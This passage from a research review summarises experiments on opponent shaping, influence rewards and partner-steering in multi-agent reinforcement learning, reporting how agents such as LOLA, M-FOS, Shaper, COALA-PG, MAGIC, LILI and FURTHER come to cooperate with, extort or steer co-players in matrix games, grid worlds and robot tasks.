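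Two shapers can do very badly together in Chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA quickly learned to go straight, which made most learning co-players swerve, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 when they played each other. Against M-FOS, LOLA got 0.87 and M-FOS got −0.94, because M-FOS started from a random policy and LOLA was already committed to going straight by the time M-FOS could respond. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, M-FOS got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

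### Matching pennies and predictability

Scores in matching pennies are a better measure of how predictable a co-player is than scores in the prisoner's dilemma. The winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Every strategy averages 0 against a co-player that chooses at random, so an agent can win consistently only by anticipating its co-player's choices.

Shaper averaged 0.9 a round against naive learners, which means it won 95% of the rounds. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, M-FOS averaged 0.20, winning 60% of rounds by repeatedly returning the learner's policy to a state that M-FOS could exploit. The Good Shepherd, which uses a fixed policy, scored 0.

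LOLA had the opposite effect when both agents used it. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, naive learners in this game kept moving between near-deterministic strategies, whereas 98.8% of LOLA agents learned to choose heads or tails at random. An agent that exploits a predictable co-player becomes predictable itself, and LOLA accounts for how the co-player will learn to exploit that. Shaping can therefore make a co-player very predictable or completely unpredictable, depending on whether the co-player can shape back.

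### Is the Coin Game a good test?

Cooperating takes a single move in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it takes a sequence of moves, because the agents have to cross a grid to reach the coins. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. As a result, if both agents take whatever they can reach, each averages 0 points.

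Foerster and colleagues trained ten pairs of each kind of agent. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from their moves, which isn't far above the 50% expected from ignoring colour. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners.

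Khan and colleagues argue that the game is a poor test of shaping because a trained agent that moves well can reach most coins before a new learner does. The learner then gets little reward to learn from, and the agent scores highly because it has already learned to navigate. They recommend checking that a new learner can make progress against an ordinary pre-trained agent before crediting any result to shaping.

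The other problem is that the current state of the grid shows what has just happened. If both agents and a coin are on one square, for instance, one of the agents has almost certainly just gone for a coin of the wrong colour. An agent can therefore punish defection without memory. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, scored higher in this game than Shaper did.

Khan and colleagues also used a harder game, IPD in the Matrix. The agents see only part of the grid and collect two types of coin, Cooperate and Defect. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The mix of coins each agent has collected serves as its probability of cooperating. The table gives average scores per episode over 100 seeds. The M-FOS agents in it learned by evolution strategies.

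| Agent facing a naive learner | Coin Game: agent | Coin Game: learner | IPD in the Matrix: agent | IPD in the Matrix: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| The Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 22.44 | 21.49 |

The same method can harm a learner in one game and help it in another. The naive learner paired with Shaper lost points in the Coin Game, but in IPD in the Matrix it earned nearly four times as much as it would have with another naive learner. In that game, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they were shaping.

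In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left the learner mostly Cooperate coins to collect. The learner was then rewarded for cooperating and continued to do so. Shaper influenced what the learner learned to do by first limiting its available actions, which isn't possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

Khan and colleagues then paired shapers that had trained only against naive learners with each other, without further weight updates. Two Shaper agents scored about 16.5 each. Shaper scored 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, which scored 20.23, but only 7.32 against M-FOS, which scored 5.08. Two Good Shepherd agents scored 0, less than two naive learners did. A shaper's success against naive learners therefore poorly predicted how it would do against another shaper.

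### Advantage Alignment with unfamiliar co-players

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a league of agents playing a version of the Coin Game with a 3-point penalty for losing a coin. They paired ten trained agents of each type with ten of every other type for 50 episodes. The league included M-FOS, LOQA, POLA and agents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors couldn't exploit them.

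Advantage Alignment's cooperation with an unconditional cooperator is notable because such a co-player is the easiest to exploit. This may be due to training, since M-FOS and Shaper train against naive learners, while Advantage Alignment agents train with each other and so have less opportunity to learn exploitation. All the policies in the league were fixed, so it measures how well an agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour, not how it would treat a co-player that was still learning.

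Duque and colleagues found the same pattern in a bargaining game. Each agent bids between 0 and 5 for every item, and each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. An agent receives its value for the item times its own bid, divided by the sum of the bids or 5, whichever is larger. With two items, one favoured by each agent, both agents get 4.33 if they bid 5 for their favourite and 1 for the other item. If one agent switches to bidding 5 for both items, it gets 4.67 and the other gets 2.67. If both switch, each gets 3, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

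PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did well together, but they kept cooperating when an ordinary PPO agent took advantage of them. Advantage Alignment agents started by bidding high, then bid with restraint when playing each other, and resisted exploitation by agents that always bid high.

The largest test in the Advantage Alignment paper was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a bush picked bare never recovers. Each evaluation placed five copies of the trained agent alongside two agents that overharvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and none of the comparison methods averaged above 0.94. Its agents kept more of the bushes alive for longer.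 The 1.63 comes from the best of ten trained agents, so it isn't the method's typical score.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits everyone. The simulator's default settings produced hardly any social dilemma, so the researchers multiplied the effectiveness of this spending by 70. Advantage Alignment agents then spent less on reducing climate risk than PPO agents did, but ended with the same risk and more total wealth.

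According to the paper, the cooperation comes from a bias early in training and has little to do with reciprocity. At that stage, an agent's estimates of its future return lag behind its improving policy, so outcomes are often better than expected and its past advantages tend to be positive. The shaping term then adds the other agents' advantages to its own, almost as if they were all sharing their rewards. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents have moved away from defection.

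### How extortion turns into cooperation

M-FOS exploited naive learners and cooperated with copies of itself. Meulemans and colleagues worked out why the same objective produces both results. They used the memory-one prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, calculated every gradient exactly, and repeated the main experiments with 32 random seeds.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained shapers against naive learners, and the shapers learned to extort them. The team found that Press and Dyson's formula for extortion fit 64 of the learned policies well but did not fit 64 random policies.

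When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Press and Dyson's three-to-one extortioner helps explain why. With the conventional payoffs, two copies of it end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection.

Suppose one of the two extortioners starts to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. The pair's total payoff rises, because mutual defection gives them 2 points a round in total and every other outcome gives them at least 5. The other agent's strategy still fixes the split at three to one, so the agent that started cooperating gets a quarter of the increase, and its gradient points towards more cooperation. The same is true of the other agent. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so each agent's extortion gives the other an incentive to stop extorting.

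In the third experiment, shapers trained in a mixed pool with naive learners came to cooperate with each other, while shapers trained only with other shapers stayed in mutual defection.

The difference is that a shaper in the second pool never sees a co-player learn during a meta-episode, so it gets no evidence that rewarding cooperation would lead to more of it. In the mixed pool, unconditional defection is no longer an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues checked the gradient there and found that it was zero for every parameter except the probability of cooperating after the agent has defected and the co-player has cooperated. Raising that probability rewards a naive learner that has just tried cooperating. Shapers that started from defection first learned to shape the naive learners in this way, and only later learned to cooperate with each other.

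Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either, because a shaper can speed up a naive learner's progress by deviating slightly from tit-for-tat. The resulting policies still cooperate fully with each other, but the shapers need naive learners to reach that cooperation and have a continuing incentive to extort them. Scores from games between shapers don't include the losses this extortion causes naive learners.

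### Testing a policy on a fresh learner

LOLA agents cooperate even when no naive learners train alongside them. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how LOLA models its co-player. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's current parameters. If the simulated learner takes only a step or two, it still behaves much like the real co-player, which is itself a shaper. LOLA's gradient then combines an incentive to shape a learner with an incentive to respond well to another extortioner. If the simulated learner takes many steps, it moves far from those parameters, and only the incentive to shape a learner remains.

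If this is right, looking further ahead should bring extortion back. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents with up to 20 look-ahead steps, using 64 seeds for each setting. The agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead, but their scores fell towards those of mutual defection when they looked many steps ahead.

Low scores, however, could mean either that the agents were defecting unconditionally or that each was trying to extort the other. To find out which, Meulemans and colleagues froze the policy of a LOLA agent trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new, randomly initialised naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, whereas an unconditional defector would have taught it to defect, so the LOLA agent was an extortioner. When they restored the missing incentive by adding the ordinary gradient against the real co-player,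 pairs with many look-ahead steps did better again.

The same test is useful for pairs with high scores, because two cooperating agents' scores with each other are the same whether they are fair to everyone or only to agents that can extort them in return.

### Cooperation with longer memories

Memory-one policies and exact gradients aren't available in most settings, so Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiments with recurrent networks whose memory spans a whole meta-episode. They trained these networks with COALA-PG. Each meta-episode had 20 games of 10 rounds, and the naive learners updated after each game on a batch of 16. The results below come from five seeds per method.

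Against only naive learners, COALA-PG agents defected little at first, drawing the learner into cooperation, and exploited it towards the end. The policy-gradient version of M-FOS defected from the start and earned less. In a mixed pool, where three-quarters of an agent's co-players were naive learners, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the learners. They had to infer from play which kind of co-player they faced. With M-FOS, the whole pool ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents in a pool without naive learners.

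The next environment, CleanUp-lite, is a two-player game on a five-by-four grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. As dirt accumulates in the river, fewer apples grow, and none grow once there are three patches of dirt. Because only apples earn points, each agent would rather harvest while the other cleans the river. An agent can also zap a nearby co-player, which usually freezes it for five steps.

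Naive learners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents shaping them, and they learned to zap less. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, so the learners earned more than learners did alongside agents trained by the comparison methods. The COALA-PG agents still exploited the learners in the sense that they left them more than their share of the cleaning, but the gap in cleaning time was smaller than with the comparison methods.

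After training in a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents that played each other divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the comparison methods. They also zapped each other less than they zapped naive learners.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

In these mixed pools, the researchers decide in advance which agents are naive learners and which are shapers. Weis and colleagues removed that distinction. Their agents are recurrent networks that learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no shaping term and no access to other agents' weight updates. Each episode is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with the payoffs used by Meulemans and colleagues. An agent plays another learning agent in half of its episodes and a fixed memory-one strategy in the other half, without being told which type of opponent it faces. The five probabilities that define each fixed strategy are drawn at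 random.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and with predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that lead to more reward. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in experiments that used ten seeds.

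Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents never met the fixed strategies. In the other, they did, but at the start of each episode they were given either the five probabilities of their co-player's fixed strategy or a signal that the co-player was a learning agent. Both variations remove the need to work out from experience who the co-player is and adjust to it. The second is more informative because it removes only the need to identify co-players and keeps them just as varied.

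To see why identifying a co-player should matter for cooperation, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. It learned to recognise a strategy within the first rounds of an episode and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it within an episode, much as a shaper extorts a naive learner over many updates.
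3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within an episode, and weight updates then made the change permanent.

In the full experiment, each agent therefore adapts within an episode, which makes it open to extortion, while its weights change between episodes in ways that exploit other agents' adaptability. If an agent can already identify its co-player as another learner, it has no need to adapt, so the co-player cannot extort it, and both defect.

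In the second stage, the extortioner averaged about 0.9 a round with PPI, which is more than its co-player got but less than the 1 that each would get from steady cooperation. With A2C it averaged about 1.25, and Weis and colleagues describe its strategy as more irregular, adversarial. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Depending on the seed, some pairs began to cooperate but later collapsed into defection.

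### Co-players that cannot refuse or leave

None of the co-players in these experiments can leave the game. A naive learner that loses 2.8 points a round against Shaper would do better to leave if it could find another naive learner, since mutual defection would lose it only 2. If co-players could leave, a shaper would have to offer them at least as much as they could get elsewhere, which would rule out the lowest co-player scores in this section. A shaper could still extort them, because an extorted co-player gets slightly more than it would from mutual defection.

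The co-players also never hold out for a better split. A naive learner accepts any small improvement in its own return, however unequal the split, and so does an agent that plays the best reply to what it has observed. A co-player that understood what the shaper was doing might defect until the split improved, as Press and Dyson suggested. The experiments with two extortioners come closest to this, but the second agent resists because it is trying to extort, not because it objects to an unfair split.

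Most of the games have two players, which makes reciprocity simple. An agent that stops cooperating punishes only the co-player that defected, whereas in a group of seven it would also hurt five bystanders. Commons Harvest and the climate simulation involve groups, but neither shows whether the agents learned to direct rewards and punishments at particular individuals.

Finally, each shaper plays the game it trained on, usually against the same type of learner. It has had thousands of attempts to discover how that learner responds, and in most of the experiments the learner restarts each time with no memory of earlier attempts. A shaper that met an unfamiliar co-player in an unfamiliar game would have to work out the payoffs and how the co-player learns during the game itself.

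## Experiments: rewards for influence and for a stable partner

Agents receive an influence reward whether their influence helps or harms the co-player, so in principle the reward could produce bullies as easily as good partners. In the original experiments it mostly produced cooperation. But those experiments leave much unresolved, and most later tests used teams whose members share one reward, so an agent had nothing to gain from bullying a teammate. Other researchers have trained agents to cope with partners that keep changing their strategy, in one case by rewarding the agent when its partner's strategy stays the same.

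### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two grid-world games for five agents. Each agent sees only part of the map and gets 1 point for every apple it collects. It can also fire a beam. It loses 1 point each time it fires, and any agent the beam hits loses 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. An agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning, so each agent would rather leave the river to the others, as in the two-player CleanUp-lite. In Harvest, as in Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. The supply lasts only if the agents leave enough apples unpicked, but each agent gains by picking one more.

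Both games are social dilemmas in which even an exploited agent earns more than it would if everyone were selfish. A group's total score is therefore a reasonable first measure of how well it cooperates.

### Three versions of the reward

All the agents learned with A3C, a standard policy-gradient method at the time, and each one collected its own reward.

In the first experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave some of the agents the influence reward for their actions. They compared these groups with plain A3C agents and with agents that could see one another's actions, even at a distance, but got no influence reward. Seeing the actions improved results, and the influence reward eventually improved them significantly more. The best results came from rewarding one agent for influence in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

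In the best Cleanup setting, the team also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. Those agents were rewarded when their own behaviour depended strongly on what the influencer had just done. The Cleanup score therefore reflects a direct reward for conditional predictability as well as a reward for influence, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The second experiment gave every agent a communication channel. At each step, an agent sent one symbol from a small set (nine in the best Cleanup setting, seven in Harvest), and all the others saw it one step later. The agents learned their moves from the apple reward alone. They learned which symbols to send from a mixture of the apple and influence rewards, or in the best Cleanup setting from the influence reward alone. A control group had the same channel but learned which symbols to send only from the apple reward.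 The agents with the influence reward learned faster than the control group and stayed ahead for most of training.

In the third experiment, each agent estimated its influence with its own learned model of the other agents. The control agents trained the same kind of model but got no reward for influence. Learning to predict the others was enough to improve on plain A3C, and the influence reward raised scores further.

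The table gives the final collective rewards. The inequity aversion scores come from Hughes and colleagues (2018), whose agents lost points when their rewards differed too much from the rest of the group's.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

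Every influence version beat plain A3C in both games, but no version was best in both. Agents that modelled one another scored more than four times as high as A3C in Cleanup but only a fifth higher in Harvest, where basic influence more than doubled the A3C score. Jaques and colleagues say their agents outperformed inequity-averse agents, but no single version did so in both games. Unlike inequity-averse agents, however, the influence agents don't need to see each other's rewards.

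### How far to trust the scores

The team searched at random over many training settings and reported results for the best one, using five random seeds. It ran an equally large search for the baselines over the settings that all the methods shared. But the influence agents had additional settings, such as the weight of the bonus and how quickly to phase it in, and picking the best of many noisy results favours whichever method has more to adjust. The influence agents still outperformed the baselines when the team averaged over the five best settings for each method.

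For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues also dropped every seed in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples. This was reasonable, because such a group gets a very high total with one fewer agent depleting the supply. But it also shows a weakness in the measure, since a group can score well because one member gets nothing.

To account for unequal sharing, the researchers multiplied each group's total reward by an index of how equally its members shared the apples, and the influence agents still scored highest. This check mattered because a high total can hide inequality. When the researchers trained agents to care about the whole group's reward, totals rose in both games, but in every Cleanup run that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent ended with zero or negative reward.

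Yu and colleagues ran something close to an independent test of the idea, using a version of the same influence reward as a baseline in three games where agents move around a plane. The reward raised the final return from 34.1 to 42.9 in a pursuit game and from −2.3 to −1.3 in a game with both teammates and rivals. In a navigation game, it raised the return from −24.5 to −23.9, a gain smaller than the spread between the baseline's training runs. These results support the general claim that rewarding influence can help agents coordinate, but they don't replicate the scores in Cleanup and Harvest, since the games and the learning algorithm were different.

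### The signalling agent and the trapped one

To see what the influencers had learned, the researchers watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, only one agent had the influence reward. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple.

The influencer's movements became a signal. When it set off towards an apple that a nearby co-player couldn't see, the co-player's action probabilities shifted, because the movement meant there was an apple in that direction. When the influencer stayed away from the apple patch, another co-player, which was cleaning the river out of sight of the apples, could infer that none had grown yet.

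The influencer gained influence by making its own behaviour easy to read, although it had not been told to be informative. This gave the other agents good reason to let their actions depend on its behaviour, which is a benign form of conditional predictability. But the researchers picked these recordings from their successful runs, so the recordings show that the reward can produce useful signals, not how often it does.

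Jaques and colleagues also built a small game called Box Trapped. One agent starts shut in a box, and the other can either open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. After training, plain A3C agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward jumped when they did.

The game gives the free agent little opportunity to do anything but help, so the result is weak evidence of kindness. Opening the box is the most obvious way to affect the trapped agent, and the free agent gives up almost nothing by doing it because there are always enough apples for both. A harder test would add a way to shut a free co-player into the box. The agent would earn the influence reward for this too, at least at the moment the door closed, because it would change what the co-player did next.

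### Do influential messages help the listener?

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages that influence the listener must help it, because the listener learns its moves only from the reward for collecting apples and can ignore the messages.

Some of the evidence fits this well. The influence-trained speakers matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than the control group did. The listeners were also selective. A speaker's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and the listener's next action depended strongly on the symbol in those steps. In the control group, the listeners' actions were almost unrelated to the symbols.

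Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

These correlations are encouraging, but they could arise even if the messages didn't help the agents collect apples. In a run where training went well, the agents may have become both more responsive to messages and better at collecting apples. A capable agent may also make better use of all its inputs. One could separate these explanations by replacing the messages with random symbols after training and checking whether the listeners' scores fell.

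The argument also assumes that a listener can ignore a useless message. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. An adversary could only add messages to what a learning agent observed, without hiding anything from the learner or changing the game or the rewards. Adversaries learned to send messages that made the learner perform worse, and others that made it perform better. By choosing its messages during training, an adversary could also gain control over how the learner behaved afterwards.

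An ideal learner would have ignored these messages, but a neural network has to learn to ignore an input. Until it does, the input affects the weights the network uses for everything else. A real learner may therefore be unable to ignore the messages, even though the rules of the game allow it.

Lu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the speakers in Cleanup and Harvest did any harm. They trained their adversaries to do harm, over the full training of many learners, whereas the influence reward is given for an immediate reaction, whether harmful or helpful. In the best Cleanup setting, the part of the network that chose the symbols received no reward for apples, so only the listeners' ability to learn protected them from bad messages.

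That protection takes time to develop, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it may be missing in a single encounter. The correlations support the argument for partners who interact repeatedly and learn well, but they provide little evidence about other partners.

### Tying the bonus to a benefit

A reward for influencing a co-player's actions does not depend on whether the influence helps. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds that information by measuring influence on returns instead. The agent earns a bonus for reciprocating, which means raising a co-player's return after the co-player has raised the agent's, and lowering it after the co-player has done something harmful.

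The pattern closely resembles the one Advantage Alignment produces, and Zhou and colleagues report that it promotes cooperation in social dilemmas between agents learning simultaneously. An agent can still harm its co-player, but now as punishment for something the co-player did, so the co-player can avoid it.

The method that Yu and colleagues call MAGIC pays for influence on teammates when the team is doing well. To measure one agent's influence, it takes the current situation and swaps the agent's action for 64 alternatives. A learned model of the game then predicts where each alternative would have left the teammates over the next three steps. The further these predicted futures are from the one that follows the agent's real action, the higher the influence score *c*. The agent's bonus is

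0.05 · κ · *c*, with κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*))

where *u* is the team's advantage at that moment, measured in standard deviations from its recent average. The factor κ acts as a gate that opens wider when things are going better than expected.

However, the gate never reaches zero. It is 0.73 when the advantage is one standard deviation above average, 0.5 when it is average and 0.27 when it is one standard deviation below. An agent that disrupts a teammate at a bad moment therefore still gets a bonus, though a smaller one. The whole team also shares a single gate value, so an agent that gets in the way while the others are doing well can receive nearly the full amount.

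Yu and colleagues tested a separate gate for each agent, and it did slightly worse than the shared gate. In the pursuit game, separate gates scored 55.9 and the shared gate scored 57.6.

The table shows how the method performs when its main parts are removed one at a time. It gives the final return in the pursuit game, where five predators cooperate, and the percentage of battles won on three maps of the strategy game StarCraft.

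| Version | Pursuit | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Looking one step ahead instead of three | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| No influence bonus | 34.1 | 75.6% |

Both parts help, but looking further ahead helps more. With only one step of lookahead, MAGIC scored about the same in the pursuit game as the older influence reward, which got 42.9 without any gate. Much of the useful influence between teammates seems to take a few steps to appear, for example when one predator gives way so another can reach a better position. Looking too far ahead hurts performance. At ten steps, the StarCraft win rate fell to 68.2%, below the result with no bonus, because the model's predictions no longer distinguished strong effects from weak ones.

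The gate helped mainly when the influence estimates were bad. With heavy random noise added to the pursuit game, agents with an ungated bonus scored 14.2, agents with no bonus scored 21.4, and agents with a gated bonus scored 22.8. These scores varied a lot over the five runs, but they suggest that rewarding badly measured influence can be worse than not rewarding influence at all, and that the gate reduces the harm.

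Yu and colleagues also proved that the bonus can't change which policy is best if the best policy beats every other by more than the largest total bonus the team could earn. With their settings for the pursuit game, their formula gives a largest total of 25 points. Any game like this has policies that are only slightly worse than the best one, so the condition fails and the proof doesn't show that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

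### Influence on things that are hard to move

*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) gives agents a bonus for jointly changing parts of the game that seldom change, whether or not this affects how anyone behaves. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration in games that give almost no reward until the team succeeds.

The simplest example has two agents and two boxes. A box barely moves unless both agents push it, and the team gets 100 points if it pushes either box to the wall and loses 1 point if it fails. Agents that push at random almost never discover that pushing the same box together can earn the 100 points.

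The bonus starts from a comparison like the one behind the influence reward. For each feature of the game, such as the position of a box, a learned model estimates how much the feature changed and how much it would have changed had one agent acted at random. The differences, added up over the agents, measure their joint influence on that feature. Two further steps then focus the agents' efforts:

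- The method keeps a running total of past influence on each feature, with older influence counting for less, and multiplies the new influence by it. Suppose a joint push scores 2. The first push earns 2, but after ten of them the total is nearly 20, so the next one earns almost 40. This encourages the agents to stick with one box.
- Features whose changes show little variety get more weight. The agents' own positions vary all the time and get little weight, while the boxes get a lot.

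Only the full method solved the box task. With the running total alone, the agents spread their efforts over everything, including their own positions. With the weights alone, they worked on the boxes but did not stay with the same box. An older method that rewards influence on features chosen by hand also failed, even though those were the right features. On a hard StarCraft map, each step helped on its own, and the two worked best together.

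The StarCraft agents learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, because an enemy's health is a feature that changes much only when they attack together. In a football game, the method often gave a high weight to the position of the opposing goalkeeper, and the agents learned to disrupt the goalkeeper. These tactics are sensible, but the enemies and the goalkeeper are also co-players, and the agents earned their bonus by making things worse for them.

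The experiments of Park and colleagues and nearly all of those on MAGIC are strictly cooperative, meaning that the learning agents share one reward. An agent that harms a teammate also lowers its own return, so these tests can't show whether a self-interested agent would use its influence to exploit a partner. The exception is the game with teammates and rivals, for which Yu and colleagues reported only their own team's score. The main evidence on agents with separate rewards still comes from Cleanup and Harvest and from the work on reciprocal influence.

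### Steering a partner that keeps changing

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, an agent designed for partners that change their strategy. LILI meets the same partner many times. The partner keeps one strategy during each meeting and may switch afterwards, depending on what LILI did.

A LILI agent never observes its partner's strategy. One network compresses the record of the last meeting into a few numbers, and another uses those numbers to predict what will happen in the next one. If the predictions are good, the numbers must capture whatever matters about the partner's next strategy. The agent uses them to choose its actions and learns to maximise its reward over the whole series of meetings. Like a shaper, it receives no bonus for influence or stability.

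In one simulated task, the agent tries to get close to a hidden target on a circle. The target moves a short way clockwise if the agent finishes a meeting inside the circle, and counterclockwise if it finishes outside. A version of LILI that optimized only for the current meeting tracked the target accurately. The full version deliberately overshot and undershot, so the target moved back and forth near the agent's starting point and the agent never had far to travel. Xie and colleagues describe this as trapping the other agent.

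LILI reduced the range of places where the target could be, so an observer who knew nothing of the agent's behaviour could have located the trapped target much more easily. Under its own rule, the target was no more predictable than before, since its next move always followed from where the agent finished.

Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always shot away from where the blocker had last made a save, and the blocker got extra reward for saves on the left. By the end of training, LILI stopped 91% of shots, compared with 44% for a standard learner with no model of the striker, which guarded only one half of the table.

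Most of that improvement probably came from anticipating the striker, because the version of LILI without long-term planning averaged a reward of 1.0 per shot, nearly as much as the full version's 1.15. The full version earned the extra reward by steering the striker, which aimed left 41% of the time against it but aimed left, middle and right equally often against the version without long-term planning. The striker could have aimed left at most 50% of the time, because its rule stopped it from shooting at the same place twice in a row.

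The striker followed a fixed script. Xie and colleagues didn't report its return, but it was clearly losing, since only 9% of its shots got past the blocker. They also tested their agents against one skilled person. The standard learner stopped 18 of 40 shots, and a version of LILI that doesn't plan to influence its opponent stopped 29. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against the robot's exact shots but failed against the person's less regular ones.

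### Waiting until a partner gives in

LILI discounts future rewards, which limits how much immediate reward it will give up to change its partner. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, removed that limit with FURTHER, a method that maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends on where the co-players' learning eventually settles, and reward lost before then doesn't affect it as long as the losses end.

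The clearest demonstration uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. FURTHER earns more when both choose Bach, and its co-player earns more when both choose Stravinsky. The co-player is a simple learner that keeps a running estimate of each choice's value and initially favours Stravinsky.

FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earning nothing until the learner's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. From then on, both chose Bach, and FURTHER earned 2 every round. LILI often settled for Stravinsky.

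Discounting limits how long an agent should hold out for the outcome it prefers. Suppose going along with Stravinsky is worth 1 per round, as in the usual version of this game. Holding out for *n* rounds and then getting 2 per round forever is better only if 2γ^*n* is more than 1. The agent should therefore wait at most 16 rounds with γ = 0.96, and at most 68 with γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises its long-run average will wait for any finite time. In practice, raising γ towards 1 didn't solve the problem for LILI, because its learning became unstable.

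Kim and colleagues plotted only the steering agent's reward, but the co-player's can be inferred from the game. The co-player ends up at the concert it likes less, which is better than sitting alone but worse than what it would have got from a partner that gave way. It also becomes completely predictable, because it has learned that only one choice brings a reward.

Two such agents could get stuck if they met, since each is prepared to wait forever. Kim and colleagues paired FURTHER with itself in a game where both players have identical payoffs and one of two equilibria is better for both. The pair reliably found the better equilibrium, while other methods sometimes got stuck in the worse one. This is a good result for cooperation, but the experiment didn't test a conflict like the one over the concert, where two stubborn agents could do as badly as LOLA's drivers did in Chicken.

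In matching pennies, FURTHER collected more reward over time than LILI or a learner that treated its co-player as fixed, and it gained more against the latter. It could therefore predict both to some degree, and in competitive games a predictable player can be exploited. In simulated sumo, FURTHER won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against the learner that treated its co-player as fixed.

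### Paying for a partner that stays the same

Agents trained with LILI and FURTHER influence their partners because doing so raises their task reward. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) added a bonus for keeping the partner stable. They reasoned that an accurate model of how a partner changes is hard to learn, and that an agent could avoid most of this difficulty by getting the partner to stop changing.

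Their agent, SILI, estimates the partner's strategy in the same way as LILI. Its reward at each step is

(1 − β) · task reward − β · *d*

where *d* measures how much the partner's estimated strategy has changed since the previous meeting. In most of the tasks the method sorts strategies into a few categories, and *d* is 1 if the category has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The usual setting was β = 0.5. In a task where the agent loses points for its distance from a target, a change of strategy then costs as much as standing one unit further away for the entire meeting.

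SILI's reward encourages predictability much more directly than an influence reward does, since the agent loses no reward when its partner always does the same thing. Still, a stable strategy doesn't require repetitive actions. A partner that always copies the agent's last move has a perfectly stable strategy, but its actions vary as much as the agent's do, so it would satisfy both kinds of reward.

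Wang and colleagues used seven simulated tasks with scripted partners, each of which the agent can hold steady if it learns how:

- In four tasks, the agent again looks for a hidden target on a circle. In three of them the target can be in one of a few places or anywhere on the circle, and it stays put if the agent finishes outside. In the fourth, the nearby targets keep moving and the only one that can stay put is further away.
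- In a driving task, the agent has to pass a slower car, which keeps to the right if the agent has made a habit of passing early on the left. Otherwise the slower car tries to cut the agent off.
- In a reaching task, a robot arm has to find the right one of three places on a table, and its partner keeps the same place in mind if the arm finishes high above the table.
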